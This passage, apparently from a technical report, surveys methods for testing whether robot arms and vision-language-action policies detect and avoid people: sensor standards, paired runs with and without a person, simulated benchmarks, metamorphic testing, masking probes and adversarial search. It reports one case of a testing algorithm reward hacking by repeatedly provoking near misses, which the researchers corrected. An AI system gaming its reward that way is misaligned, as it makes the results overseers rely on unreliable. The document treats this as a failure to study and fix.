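Four kinds of glove, three levels of light, five postures and three carried objects make 180 combinations. If ten people each perform every combination once, at 20 seconds an entry, the 1,800 entries take only ten hours. The team can then spend another day repeating the failed combinations to see whether they fail every time. But these entries come from only ten people, so they are weak evidence of how well the detector would work on an eleventh. Taiwo and Ekechi addressed a similar problem in their videos by resampling ten-second blocks instead of treating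 frames as independent.

### What sensor standards test

Safety sensors usually have to detect standard objects, known as test pieces. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61496-3, last revised in *Safety of machinery* (2025), covers laser scanners and similar devices that send out near-infrared light and measure the reflection. The manufacturer states the smallest object the device can detect, which must be between 30 and 200 millimetres across. The device must then respond to a test piece of that size anywhere in its detection zone, whether the piece is moving or still.

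The test pieces represent people in clothing that is hard for the scanner to detect. Acktar, which makes coatings for these test pieces, says in *Safety Scanner calibration* that the black test piece for an earlier edition of the standard was a cylinder at least 200 millimetres long that reflected only 1.6 to 2.0 per cent of the scanner's light. IEC notes that a device may still miss mirror-like surfaces or objects darker than the clothing IEC considered. The device can also have a blind region directly in front of its window. If that region is more than 50 millimetres deep, the standard requires extra measures to prevent a person or body part from going undetected there.

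A scanner can pass these tests and still miss a hand at a particular table. One specified for 70-millimetre objects can miss a finger or a hand seen edge-on. A scanner that measures in a single plane will also miss an arm above that plane. Buyers should compare the stated object size with the body part they need to detect, then move a test piece of that size through the zone after installation.

IEC 61496-3 does not cover complex classification, such as distinguishing a person from a box. The technical specification IEC TS 62998-1 (IEC, 2019) covers sensors that do this. IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), Slovenian for "safety of machinery", is a draft of the full standard that would replace it. According to the draft, the IEC 61496 tests represent parts of adult bodies, and the draft adds an annex with children's body measurements. It also lists wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands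 as objects that sensors in public places may have to detect. IEC says the draft may change, so manufacturers can't yet claim conformity with a finished standard. A companion specification, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), gives guidance on the material properties of the people and objects a sensor has to detect.

### Detecting any object or only people

A conventional safety scanner can detect any kind of object, and whether it misses one depends on the object's size, reflectivity and position, so a tester can map its weak spots with a cylinder. A person detector can miss somebody who is large, bright and in the middle of the image if that person looks unlike the people in its training data. No single test piece can represent all the ways people look, so a person detector needs to be tested with many people, as described above.

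Using both a camera-based person detector and a scanner can help because they tend to fail at different times. The scanner may still pick up infrared light reflected from a dark glove that the person detector misses, and a hand above the scanner's plane may be clearly visible to the camera. Both can also fail together, for instance when a raised box lid blocks them.

Some any-object detectors are themselves learned. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory cell in which a neural network estimates how much of the space around the robot is occupied. The robot stops if objects occupy more than 0.1 per cent of an inner zone, and slows to 70 per cent of its normal speed if they reach that share only in an outer zone. The network does not need to recognise a person, but the threshold could cause it to miss someone who occupies little of the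 zone. In a zone of one cubic metre, 0.1 per cent is a litre, which is more than the volume of a hand, although a coarse measuring grid could overestimate the hand's volume. The researchers call the system a factory-validated prototype and do not claim that it is certified.

### Treating every unknown object as a person

A robot with a person detector can also treat every unrecognised object as a person, much as Cruise's software did after a collision. At the packing table, this rule would protect a worker whose hand the detector registers but cannot identify. The rule would fail if the detector missed her hand or confidently labelled her glove a box, which is possible when it has a closed list of classes.

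If a robot must stop for any item its detector can't identify, the time lost depends on how reliably the detector identifies the goods. Suppose 600 items an hour cross the table and each needless stop lasts five seconds. If the detector fails on one item in 50, the robot makes 12 needless stops and loses one minute an hour. If the owner introduces a product the detector has never seen, all 600 items could trigger a stop, and the robot would lose 50 minutes an hour. The staff would soon look for a way to switch the rule off. A tester should therefore measure needless stops with new products as well as familiar ones.

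Taiwo and Ekechi tested a different cautious rule, which ignored how far a pedestrian was from the robot along the camera's line of sight. When given the pedestrians' true positions, the rule never missed a danger. But 68 to 94 per cent of its stop decisions were needless, and for 22 to 52 per cent of the time the robots stood still when nobody was within the danger distance.

With a real detector, the same caution left many dangers undetected. The table shows what happened in one scene when a robot could respond to any pedestrian nearby:

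| Stopping rule | Time stopped needlessly | Dangerous moments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore distance along the line of sight | 20.6 per cent | 13.0 per cent |
| Use the estimated distance | 1.1 per cent | 40.6 per cent |
| Use the estimated distance with a safety margin | 11.7 per cent | 15.1 per cent |

The safety margin grew with the uncertainty of the pedestrian's estimated position. Compared with the first rule, it nearly halved needless stopping but slightly increased misses. With a poor method of estimating positions, however, adding the margin multiplied needless stops by 2.4 to 3.3. None of the rules could respond to a pedestrian the software had not located, so improving detection has to come before adjusting the rule.

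A robot can also slow down for unknown objects instead of stopping. If the packing robot slows to 70 per cent of its normal speed for ten seconds, it loses three seconds of work, while a full stop would lose all ten. The slower speed still has to be safe at the robot's distance from the object.

Another option is to change the zones so that fewer people trigger them unnecessarily. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a system that tracks people around a robot cell on camera, distinguishes those working at the cell from those passing by, and proposes new protective zones for a safety engineer to review. This could remove many needless stops, but the camera system can miss people too, and someone who has walked past every day may one day lean in to help. If the engineer shrinks a zone because people only pass through it, the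 register needs another row for the assumption that nobody reaches in from the walkway.

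## Running the same task with and without a person

Once the testers know which hands the packing robot's sensors can detect, they can switch on the arms and see how the robot responds to those hands. A paired test runs the same task with and without a person and keeps everything else the same. If the arm moves the same way in both runs, even though a hand is in its path in one of them, the robot is acting on a person-absent assumption. Testers need the run without a person because a robot that drops a stapler next to a worker may drop staplers just as often when it is alone.

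### Building a pair

The tester first fixes everything except the person: the policy version, the written instruction, the arms' starting position, the lighting and the position of every item on the table. A simulator can reproduce all of this exactly, but on a real table the tester has to rely on marks and a photograph. Many policies also use random numbers to generate each motion. The tester can reuse the same numbers in simulation, while on a real robot, running each arrangement several times helps.

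The robot then packs alone, with the goods in perhaps 50 different arrangements. The tester repeats each arrangement with a simulated person or a dummy. In separate runs, the person fills her own box, does part of the robot's job, takes the item the robot is about to grip, and reaches across the arm's path for a roll of tape.

Each run produces three separate results: whether the robot touched the person, how close it came, and whether it finished the task. Combining them into a single score could hide serious failures. A robot that freezes whenever somebody appears avoids hitting anyone but doesn't pack anything, and one that pushes the worker's hand aside can still finish packing. The tester should also record the arm's speed at the closest point, since passing 5 centimetres from a hand is more dangerous at full speed than at a crawl.

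The closest distance between the arm and the person is hard to interpret alone, because it depends on where the person happened to be. For comparison, the tester lays the hand's recorded positions over the run without a person and calculates how close the arm would have come to the hand. If the answer is 4 centimetres and the arm also came within 4 centimetres of the real hand, it probably didn't respond to the hand, whereas if it stayed 25 centimetres away, it did respond.

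Evaluators should compare results arrangement by arrangement. Suppose the robot packs successfully in 45 of 50 arrangements when alone and in 38 when a person interrupts. The difference of seven could come from nine arrangements in which it succeeded only when alone and two in which it succeeded only with the person there. Evaluators should watch the videos of those nine first. A program can also help choose the arrangements. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) uses one to search for those most likely to cause failure.

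### Two planners that differ only in what they know

HARP-Bench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, contains 37 simulated tasks with a person, and each robot attempts every task 100 times. The people are avatars animated from recordings of human performers. In seven tasks the avatar's behaviour gives the robot a cue, in ten it completes part of the job, in ten it interrupts, and in ten it does unrelated work nearby. Several tasks are versions of the same job. In bowl stacking, for instance, the avatar may add a bowl to the stack, pick one up to inspect it, or leave the bowls alone. If the robot touches the avatar, the attempt counts as a failure even if the bowls end up stacked.

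The two planners mentioned earlier come from this benchmark. They use the same sequence of steps for each task, the same grasps and the same path planner. Only one also receives information about the person, which consists of the avatar's pose, the start and end of each of its actions, and the sub-goal that follows from each action.

| | Not informed about the person | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 48 per cent | 99 per cent |
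| Attempts with a collision | 29.9 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Average closest distance | 12.6 cm | 15.8 cm |
| Time spent within 10 cm of the person | 9.4 per cent | 5.7 per cent |

This comparison is a large-scale version of replaying an accident with the missing facts supplied. The uninformed planner has no extra software bugs, and its arm is just as capable as the informed planner's. It collided in three out of ten attempts because its world model had no person in it. It is unknown how much the avatar's pose alone would have helped.

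As the last row shows, even the informed planner, which never touched anyone, spent 5.7 per cent of its time within 10 centimetres of the avatar. A robot has to come close to a person to hand them something. A tester who allowed no time within 10 centimetres would wrongly reject this planner, so each task needs its own distance limit.

### Why a bystander is too easy a test

The 48 per cent average covers very different results for the four kinds of activity. The table gives success rates in per cent for the uninformed planner and four learned policies. Two of the policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, imitate demonstrations without large-scale pretraining. The other two, π0 (a predecessor of π0.5) and SmolVLA (a smaller model), are VLAs.

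| What the person does | Uninformed planner | ACT | Diffusion Policy | π0 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a cue | 38 | 11 | 17 | 16 | 11 |
| Completes part of the job | 54 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Interrupts | 0 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Works nearby | 97 | 18 | 13 | 31 | 9 |
| All tasks | 48 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 6 |
| Attempts with a collision, all tasks | 29.9 | 10.2 | 17.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 |

A planner with no information about people succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts when the avatar only worked nearby, but almost never when the avatar interrupted. A tester who used only bystanders would have approved it. Any collision counts as a failure, so the planner hit a bystander in at most 3 per cent of those attempts, and the bystanders' work evidently rarely took them into the arm's path. The planner's overall collision rate was 29.9 per cent, so it must have collided in about 40 per cent of attempts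 at the other 27 tasks.

The same weakness affects some tasks in which the person seems to matter. In one, the avatar carries a plate towards a microwave, which is the robot's cue to open the door. The uninformed planner succeeded every time, because its job was to open the door whether or not anybody approached. The same planner never succeeded at taking a kitchen knife from the avatar's hand and putting it away.

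A tester can find out in advance which tests are too easy by trying them on a robot that is certain to ignore people. The simplest way is to record the arms' movements with nobody at the table, then play them back with a dummy there. If the replay passes a test, that test can't show that the learned policy takes people into account. For the packing robot, this would probably rule out every test in which the dummy stays on its own side of the table.

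Bystander tests can still reveal that a robot performs worse simply because a person is in view. Zhou and colleagues trained ACT separately for each of 25 tasks, using only demonstrations with nobody present. Its average success rate was 42 per cent when the robot was alone and 14 per cent when a person worked nearby, although the goal was the same. Some of the additional failures may have been collisions, but the uninformed planner, which uses no camera images, did very well around bystanders, so the unfamiliar images probably also contributed. ACT's success rate was 10 per cent when the person completed part of the task and 5 per cent when the person interrupted.

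Training on an equal number of demonstrations that included people raised the average over these three situations from 10 to 15 per cent and left performance without a person almost unchanged. This improvement is small, and much smaller than one might expect from Song and colleagues' results on real robots.

### The most successful policy was not the safest

Each of the four policies in the table was trained on 300 demonstrations with people for each task, but they succeeded in only 6 to 19 per cent of attempts. π0 was the most successful overall, but it hit the avatar twice as often as ACT and came closer on average, to 9.5 centimetres compared with ACT's 13.3. A buyer who compared the policies by task success would have picked π0 despite its more frequent collisions.

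ACT's lower collision rate may not reflect caution, because a policy that fumbles its first grasp may never get near the person. A low collision rate is better evidence of caution when the policy also finishes its tasks. Failing early doesn't guarantee safety, though, since SmolVLA had both the lowest success rate and the highest collision rate of the four policies.

π0's success at stacking bowls depended heavily on what the person did. It stacked the bowls in 93 of 100 attempts with an avatar working nearby, but the number fell to 32 when the avatar picked up a bowl to inspect it, and to 2 when the avatar helped by adding a bowl to the stack. Across all tasks, Zhou and colleagues attribute 60 to 66 per cent of the learned policies' failures to problems with handling objects and recovering after the person had changed something. Most failures were therefore not collisions, but a robot that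 keeps reaching for an item the worker has already packed is reaching into her workspace.

The team also tried one job on a real arm, which had to put objects from a table into a bin. The policy was ACT, trained entirely in simulation, with 30 trials for each combination:

| Training data | Alone | Person adds an object | Person takes the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No person | 40 per cent | 13 per cent | 0 per cent |
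| Matching activity by a person | Not tested | 33 per cent | 0 per cent |

The fall from 40 to 13 per cent, or from 12 successes to 4, is the clearest evidence that the effect of a person isn't limited to the simulator. The recovery to 33 per cent is less certain, because with 30 trials each, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. No policy coped with a person who took the object. The team could not measure the distance between person and robot precisely enough, so these trials left out the bystander condition and measured only task success. They therefore provide no evidence about collisions with a real person.

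Zhou and colleagues state that safety in simulation is not evidence of safe deployment, and they acknowledge their benchmark's limits. The main one is that the avatars follow a script, so they don't flinch, hesitate or try again from the other side, as a worker would when an arm comes towards her. This could bias the results either way, since real people avoid some collisions that an avatar walks into and cause others by changing their minds. The simulator also simplifies sensing and contact, and the scores don't measure whether a robot waited when it should have.

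### Hands in the way and tasks that end badly

Two other simulated benchmarks cover parts of the same problem. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight VLAs on collision-free demonstrations and tested them on several groups of tasks, two of which involve people. The robot works with a simulated human figure in the human-interaction group, and has to do its task with a simulated hand holding an object in the way in the hand-avoidance group. Each group has five tasks at each of three difficulty levels, and any breach of a safety rule ends the attempt as a failure. The table gives the percentage success rates of four of the VLAs at each level.

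| VLA | Human interaction | Hand avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 84.7, 88.7, 83.3 | 55.3, 58.7, 51.3 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 74.7, 85.3, 73.3 | 50.7, 54.7, 50.0 |
| π0 | 26.0, 30.0, 20.7 | 3.3, 4.7, 0.7 |
| OpenVLA | 4.0, 22.0, 0.7 | 0.0, 20.7, 0.0 |

All eight VLAs did worse at avoiding a hand than at interacting with a person, at every level, so a good score for interacting with people is a poor guide to how a robot treats a hand in its path. But these are not paired tests. In hand avoidance, the hand keeps still at the first level and moves at the second, and seven of the eight VLAs scored higher at the second. The robot's tasks also differed between the two levels, so the scores don't show that a moving hand is easier to avoid. Testing that would require repeating a single task with the same hand, first still and then moving.

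Judging danger by success rates also overstates it, because many failures involve no collision. At the hardest level of hand avoidance, π0.5 failed in nearly half its attempts but collided in only 10 per cent. In many failed attempts at the benchmark's tasks, the arms stopped, swung back and forth or ran out of time. A conventional planner that knew the exact position of everything succeeded in 87 per cent of attempts without a single collision, so most of the tasks were feasible.

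Cui and colleagues ran one exploratory comparison that resembles a paired test in reverse. They took scenes in which π0.5 had learned to steer around objects on the table, and removed the objects. The arm then moved straight to its target. If it had still made the detour, it would have been repeating a memorised path, which would be little use for avoiding objects in other positions. The reverse test is just as useful at the packing table. If a robot pulls its arms back every few seconds whether or not anyone reaches in, it will seem to be making room for the person in many tests, and only a run without a person will show that it isn't responding to them.

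They also trained two VLAs on demonstrations without obstacles. In the benchmark's scenes, π0.5 collided in 60.3 per cent of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, in 64.0 per cent. The obstacles differ from people in many ways, and Cui and colleagues note that even their simulated people aren't as unpredictable as real ones. Still, the result is consistent with what Song and colleagues found when they left people out of the training data.

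The second benchmark contains no people, but it shows most clearly why a tester should record success and safety separately. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 tasks that a robot can complete either safely or unsafely. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is resting on the can. If it simply moves the can, the bottle falls, but an ordinary benchmark would still count the task as done. Averaged over four policies, the robots completed the task in 33.7 per cent of attempts but did so safely in only 9.8 per cent, so about 71 per cent of the successes were unsafe.

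Luo and colleagues report that a version of GR00T left an unsafe scene behind in 39 per cent of the relevant attempts, less often than the other policies. But it completed only about 11 per cent of tasks, so it may have looked safer because it rarely got as far as putting anything down.

Adding safety instructions did not solve the problem. Safe successes rose from 9.8 to 10.1 per cent when the instruction asked the robot to be safe in general terms, but fell to 5.9 per cent when it described the specific hazard. Anyone who hopes to make the packing robot careful by adding "a person is working next to you" to its instruction should first run the paired tasks with and without those words.

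Two of the benchmark's rules are worth copying. Luo and colleagues kept a task only if it had at least one safe solution and at least one tempting unsafe one, since otherwise every robot would fail or every robot would pass. They also kept each scene running for five seconds after the robot had reached its goal, which gave a badly placed object time to fall. At the packing table, the recording should also continue after the last item is in the box, because the arms still have to pass the worker on their way back to their resting position. To check their automatic scoring, Luo and colleagues had people judge 240 videos, and the program found about 99 per cent of the violations the judges saw.

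### Testing without knowing the right motion

A robot arm that meets a person's hand could stop, wait, go around or do another item first, so testers can't specify one correct path. Software testers call the lack of a known right answer the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing two runs. The tester states how the second run should differ from the first, given what changed between them, and looks for pairs that break this rule. Running the same task with and without a person is one example.

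Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, tried the method on five VLAs in simulation, without people. They used two kinds of relation. Some changes should leave the path alone, such as replacing "pick" with "grab" in the instruction, altering the brightness, or adding an object that isn't in the way. Others should change it, such as moving the target or telling the robot not to pick it up. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the paths in the two runs, d is the distance between them and δ is a tolerance, the two kinds of relation are roughly

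d(τ₁, τ₂) ≤ δ for a change that shouldn't matter, and

d(τ₁, τ₂) ≥ δ for one that should.

They used the Fréchet distance for d. If two people joined by a leash walk the two paths, one on each, at any speed but never turning back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end.

Starting from 1,864 successful runs, they made one change of each of five kinds and obtained 9,320 pairs. They then compared the broken relations with an ordinary check of whether the robot had reached its goal:

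| Tolerance | Only the relation failed | Only the goal check failed | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3,527 | 640 | 3,655 |
| 20 cm | 1,991 | 1,776 | 2,519 |
| 30 cm | 882 | 2,877 | 1,418 |

At every tolerance, each method found problems that the other missed. The relations were better at revealing collisions, unsteady motion and needless detours, and adding an irrelevant object broke them most often. The totals are less informative about the VLAs, however, because Valle and colleagues chose the three tolerances partly from the results, at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentile of the measured distances. Given that choice, roughly 80, 50 and 20 per cent of pairs should break the relation, and the table gives 77, 48 and 25 per cent. Valle and colleagues also stress that a broken relation is only a potential fault.

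A tester at the packing table can avoid this circularity by setting the tolerance before adding a person. If repeated runs of the same arrangement, with nobody there, produce paths up to 6 centimetres apart, a difference of 5 centimetres in a run with a person means nothing. These relations would then cover several rows of the register:

| What changes between the two runs | What should follow |
|---|---|
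| A person stands two metres from the table | The path stays within the usual variation |
| The person puts on dark gloves | The arm keeps at least as far from her hand as before |
| A hand enters the arm's path | The arm slows, stops or moves away before it is within 20 cm |
| The hand stays five seconds longer | The arm returns about five seconds later |

Comparing paths is not enough to test the third relation. The Fréchet distance does not measure speed, so it cannot distinguish an arm that slows sharply beside a hand from one that follows the same path at full speed.

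Testers also have to be careful with relations that require the robot's behaviour to stay the same. Valle and colleagues added an object 10 centimetres from the target, and a robot that gave it a little extra room could break the relation. That standard is reasonable for an apple, but a robot should give a person's hand more room. A team that tested only relations of this kind would reward the robot for ignoring people, so each one needs to be paired with a relation that requires the robot to respond to the person.

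### Following up a failed pair

Suppose the packing robot fails the third relation. A hand enters zone 2, and the arm sweeps through as it did in the empty run. With a pipeline, the log shows whether the detector reported the hand. With a VLA, the tester can edit the hand out of the recorded images given to the network and see whether the motion changes.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, use a general version of this masking test. They hide many random combinations of regions in an image and measure each time how far the VLA's action moves from the original. If o is the original image, o′ the edited one and π the policy, the change is

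δ = ‖π(o′) − π(o)‖².

A region's score is based on the average change over all the combinations that hid it. Zhang and colleagues fill the hidden regions with a blurred copy of the image rather than black, because a black patch is unlike anything in the training data and could change the action by itself. A tester with a failed pair can do better by filling each hidden region with the same part of the table from the empty run, taken when the arms were in the same position.

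The tester has to hide the hand, its shadow and the visible part of the worker's arm in every camera image the network receives. The tester also needs three control measurements. The invented figures below show how far the gripper's next position moves in each case.

| What the tester hides | Change in the gripper's next position |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but with new random numbers | 0.3 cm |
| A piece of empty table the size of the hand | 0.4 cm |
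| The worker's hand | 0.4 cm |
| The stapler the robot is reaching for | 3.1 cm |

The first two rows show how much the motion changes for reasons unrelated to the hand, and hiding the hand changes it no more than that. In the last row, hiding something the robot does use changes the motion a great deal, which confirms that the method works. The tester should repeat the measurement on images from several different times before the contact, because the network may respond to the hand only when it is very close.

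A result like this means either that the network did not detect the hand, or that it did but the information never affected the motion. Masking can't distinguish between these explanations, and a probe alone can't show that the network uses what it detects, so the tester needs both. The probe uses the network's internal activations to predict whether a hand is in view. The paired runs provide its training data because the runs in each pair differ only in whether the person is present. The probe must also be accurate on arrangements that were not in its training data.

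| Does hiding the hand change the motion? | Can the probe tell that a hand is there? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Not seen |
| No | Yes | Seen but not used |
| Yes | Yes | Used, but the response is too weak, too late or wrong |
| Yes | No | A poor probe, or an effect of the editing |

The first explanation is the least certain, because a better probe might have found the hand. If it is correct, the remedy might be a closer camera or a network that processes finer detail. If the network detects the hand but doesn't use that information, a new camera wouldn't help, and the team should add demonstrations in which the operator pulls the arms back. If the hand already affects the motion, the team should look at the timing and size of the retreats in its existing data.

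Researchers can also cut connections inside the network instead of editing images. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) stopped the part of π0.5 that generates motion from using the camera images. The model's success rate on a set of long simulated tasks fell from 93.5 per cent to zero. Cutting off the written instruction at the same stage made almost no difference on three of four sets of tasks, but OpenVLA failed every task without access to its instruction. The two models differ so much that such a result for one is no evidence about the other. π0.5 depends heavily on its camera images, but a policy can use images to find a stapler and still ignore the hand beside it.

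Zhang and colleagues also turn their scores into a single number, the share of influential regions that belong to irrelevant parts of the scene, such as the wall, reflections or stray objects. A lower share was associated with better performance in unfamiliar surroundings. But they count only the robot, the objects it needs for the task and the surfaces that support them as relevant. A worker filling her own box at the same table would probably count as irrelevant, so a policy that ignored her completely would score better than one that responded to her. Before using such a measure on the packing robot, a tester would have to count people as relevant too.

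## Searching simulation for dangerous situations nobody listed

Every test described so far depends on somebody first thinking of a situation, such as a dark glove or a hand behind a raised lid. Search-based testing automatically looks for situations missing from the assumption register. The tester puts a simulated person next to a simulated robot and lets an algorithm control the person. The algorithm tries different movements and keeps developing the ones that bring the person closest to being hit.

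### How the search works

The algorithm repeatedly chooses a behaviour for the person, runs the simulation, scores how dangerous the result was, and uses the score to adjust the next behaviour. Suppose the simulated packing worker reaches for a stapler and the nearest robot arm passes 40 centimetres from her hand. In the next run she reaches half a second later, and the gap shrinks to 15 centimetres. The algorithm then tries more late reaches until one ends in contact or the computing time runs out.

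The score has to rise before anything goes wrong. If each run yielded only "contact" or "no contact", nearly all of them would end without contact and the algorithm would have nothing to adjust to. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020), in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, reward the algorithm after each movement with

danger = e^v / (1 + d²),

where d is the distance between person and robot and v is the speed of the robot's fastest joint. In metres and metres per second, a robot moving at 1 metre a second scores 1.4 when it is a metre away and 2.7 when it is 10 centimetres away. A robot standing still 10 centimetres away scores only 1.0. If a run ends without contact, the algorithm also receives a penalty, which is larger the safer the final position was.

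### Robot cells with planted flaws

Huck and his colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology brought this kind of search to industrial robot cells after researchers had used it on aircraft systems and self-driving cars. Their first cell had fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain, which together kept a person from touching the robot while it moved. The team then planted one flaw at a time and checked whether the search found it.

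The simulated person could combine five walking movements with six movements of the upper body, and made eight such moves per run, each lasting a fifth of a second. That allows 30⁸, or about 656 billion, different runs of 1.6 seconds. Each search could try only 200 of them. The team used Monte Carlo tree search, which records the moves it has tried as a branching tree and returns more often to the branches with high scores, while still trying new ones. It compared two versions of this algorithm with random sampling. The table shows how many of ten searches found each flaw:

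| Planted flaw | Random sampling | Tree search, version 1 | Tree search, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laser scanner covers too narrow a zone | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| The robot's elbow sticks out into the maintenance bay | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Part of the fence is missing | 8 | 10 | 10 |

*Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) gave the simulated person a jointed arm that could reach around barriers, and counted a contact as unsafe only if its force could exceed the limit for the body part touched. People who had not helped develop the method built six workplaces, each with one deliberate flaw. In one, two robots worked side by side, each with its own scanner zone. Stepping into one zone stopped only that zone's robot, so a person standing there could reach the other robot while it was still running. An engineer who checked each scanner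 separately could easily overlook this flaw.

Each method ran 60 searches, ten per workplace. Tree search found the flaw in 59 searches and random sampling found it in 53. For the two robots, tree search needed 69 runs on average and random sampling needed 174. Random sampling's high success rate means that most of these flaws were not well hidden. The comparison doesn't show how well either method would find a danger that arises at one entry in 10,000.

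In the one case where tree search missed a flaw, the simulated person kept reaching around a fence and touching the robot with a force below the limit. This contact earned a fairly high score, so the search settled on it and never found the more forceful contact close by. A tester can reduce this risk by repeating the search from different starting points.

The method treats the robot as a black box. Huck and colleagues expect this to be useful for systems that contain neural networks, though they did not test one. They assumed that the same human movements always produce the same robot response. A VLA that uses random numbers breaks this assumption unless the tester reuses the same numbers, as in the paired tests.

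### Keeping the simulated worker believable

If the algorithm earns points only for danger, it may have the worker throw herself across the table. The robot's maker could reasonably dismiss such a contact. Adaptive stress testing, the method on which Huck and colleagues built, therefore also rewards the algorithm for choosing probable actions. In simplified form,

score = danger + λ ln p,

where p is the probability that a real person would behave this way and λ sets how much probability counts. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the second term is a penalty that grows as the behaviour becomes less likely.

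Suppose three behaviours at the packing table all end in the same contact, with a danger of 20, and λ is 1. Reaching back for a dropped stapler happens on one entry in 20 and scores 17.0. Snatching at a box that is about to fall happens on one entry in 10,000 and scores 10.8. Diving across the table happens on one entry in ten million and scores 3.9. The algorithm will rightly concentrate on the dropped stapler, but it should also find the falling box, because at 80,000 entries a year a worker will snatch at one about eight times. The tester should therefore keep λ small enough for the search to reach behaviours that are rare on any single entry but likely within a year.

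In their first study, Huck and colleagues left this reward out because they wanted to find hazards however improbable they were. This choice gives the people who review the results more work. In the second study, an engineer replays each unsafe contact and decides whether it could really happen. Some of the contacts could not happen, partly because the simulation also counted those in which the robot was moving away from the person.

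Estimating p requires recordings of how people behave, and no recording contains everything they might do. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) avoids probabilities by starting from the worker's normal routine. In its example, a worker fetches parts for a robot in six steps, choosing from four actions: walking to the other station, picking up a part, waiting, and putting the part down. Six steps with four possible actions each give 4,096 sequences. If the tester also tries five values each for walking speed and the two coordinates where the worker puts the part down, there are 512,000 behaviours, which would take 59 days to simulate at ten seconds each.

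The team first removes sequences that are physically impossible, such as putting down a part before picking it up. It then ranks the rest by how many basic errors separate them from the normal routine. A basic error is adding a step, skipping one, replacing one, or reversing two neighbouring steps. For example, if the packing worker normally fills a box, closes the lid and pushes the box away, then pushing it away before closing the lid is one error. The search tries sequences with one error before those with three, since most real mistakes differ only slightly from a routine.

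This ranking suits production work better than maintenance. A technician freeing a jammed box has no fixed sequence of steps, and a passer-by has no task at the table. If a tester measured everyone's behaviour against the packing routine, the technician's movements would fall near the end of the list, even though the technician behind the arms came first in the register.

### When the algorithm exploits its score

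The team later used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) tested a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory. The robot's controller predicts where a person will walk and steers around them, and laser scanners can stop the robot if that fails. The algorithm controlled the walking speed and direction of a simulated worker. It earned a small reward when the worker was close to the moving robot and a much larger one when they collided.

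In one version of the test, the algorithm collected these rewards at every moment of a run. It learned to walk the worker in front of the robot until the scanner stopped the robot, move the worker aside so that the robot started again, and repeat this until time ran out. The near misses added up to a high total reward without a collision. This reward hacking was sometimes so persistent that it stalled the simulations. The team solved the problem by rewarding only the most dangerous moment of each run, which also cut the average computing time by 19 to 61 per cent, depending on the set-up.

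With the corrected reward, the algorithm found more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 comparisons, compared with 19 for the original reward. But the collisions were often alike. The team sorted them into up to nine types for each set-up, by features such as speed, direction and whether the scanner had triggered. Of the 78 types across the nine set-ups, the corrected version found 62, the original 61 and random sampling 59. Hundreds of simulated collisions could therefore all come from one flaw. Testers should group the contacts by cause, repair or exclude each cause, and then search again.

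A score can also steer the search away from a hazard entirely. The score in the study of worker routines is zero when the robot moves slower than a set threshold, typically 0.25 metres a second. At the packing table, an arm that slowly pressed a hand against the edge of a box would score zero, so the score would not guide the search towards such cases. A tester who wants to find trapped hands needs a score that counts slow contact as dangerous.

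### Searching for scenes in which a VLA fails

Searches aimed at VLAs are more recent and have mostly varied the objects on the table. The program by Kanwal and colleagues, mentioned above, describes each simulated scene by the type, position and orientation of the object the robot must pick up. After each test, it trains a small model to predict from this description whether the robot will fail. It then generates a batch of new scenes and picks one for the next test.

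In one variant, each candidate receives a score of

αp + (1 − α)D,

where p is the predicted probability of failure and D, between 0 and 1, measures how much the scene differs from those already tested. The weight α rises from 0 to 0.85 as testing proceeds. Halfway through 200 tests it is 0.5, so an unfamiliar scene (p = 0.4, D = 0.9) scores 0.65 and beats a familiar one that is likely to fail (p = 0.8, D = 0.2), which scores 0.50. By test 170 the order has reversed, with 0.48 for the unfamiliar scene and 0.71 for the familiar one. The program explores first and then concentrates on the weaknesses it has found.

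The table compares the percentage of failures among randomly chosen scenes with the percentage for the most effective variant of the program. Each figure is an average over ten rounds of 200 tests.

| VLA | Random scenes | Searched scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6 | 65.3 |
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 60.0 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 97.5 |

Choosing scenes only because they differed from earlier ones raised the failure rate by at most 1.5 percentage points over random choice, so the gain came from predicting failures. OpenVLA failed nearly everywhere, so finding its failures required no search.

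The same GR00T policy had a success rate of 64.4 per cent in random scenes and 34.7 per cent in the program's scenes. Kanwal and colleagues describe this as a fall in the policy's success rate, but only the scenes changed. The lower rate shows that the program is good at finding failures, not how often the robot will fail at work. The higher rate is an estimate of that only if the random scenes resemble the robot's real workload.

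The study covered one task, seven objects and no people. To use the method at the packing table, a tester would describe each scene by where the hand enters, how fast it moves, which glove it wears and where the gripper is at that moment. The predictor would probably have to change too, because it can't be trained until the tests have produced both a success and a failure, and a cautious policy may not fail for a long time. π0.5 had no collisions in 92 entries in the experiments by Song and colleagues. Predicting the closest distance between arm and hand would let training begin with the first test.

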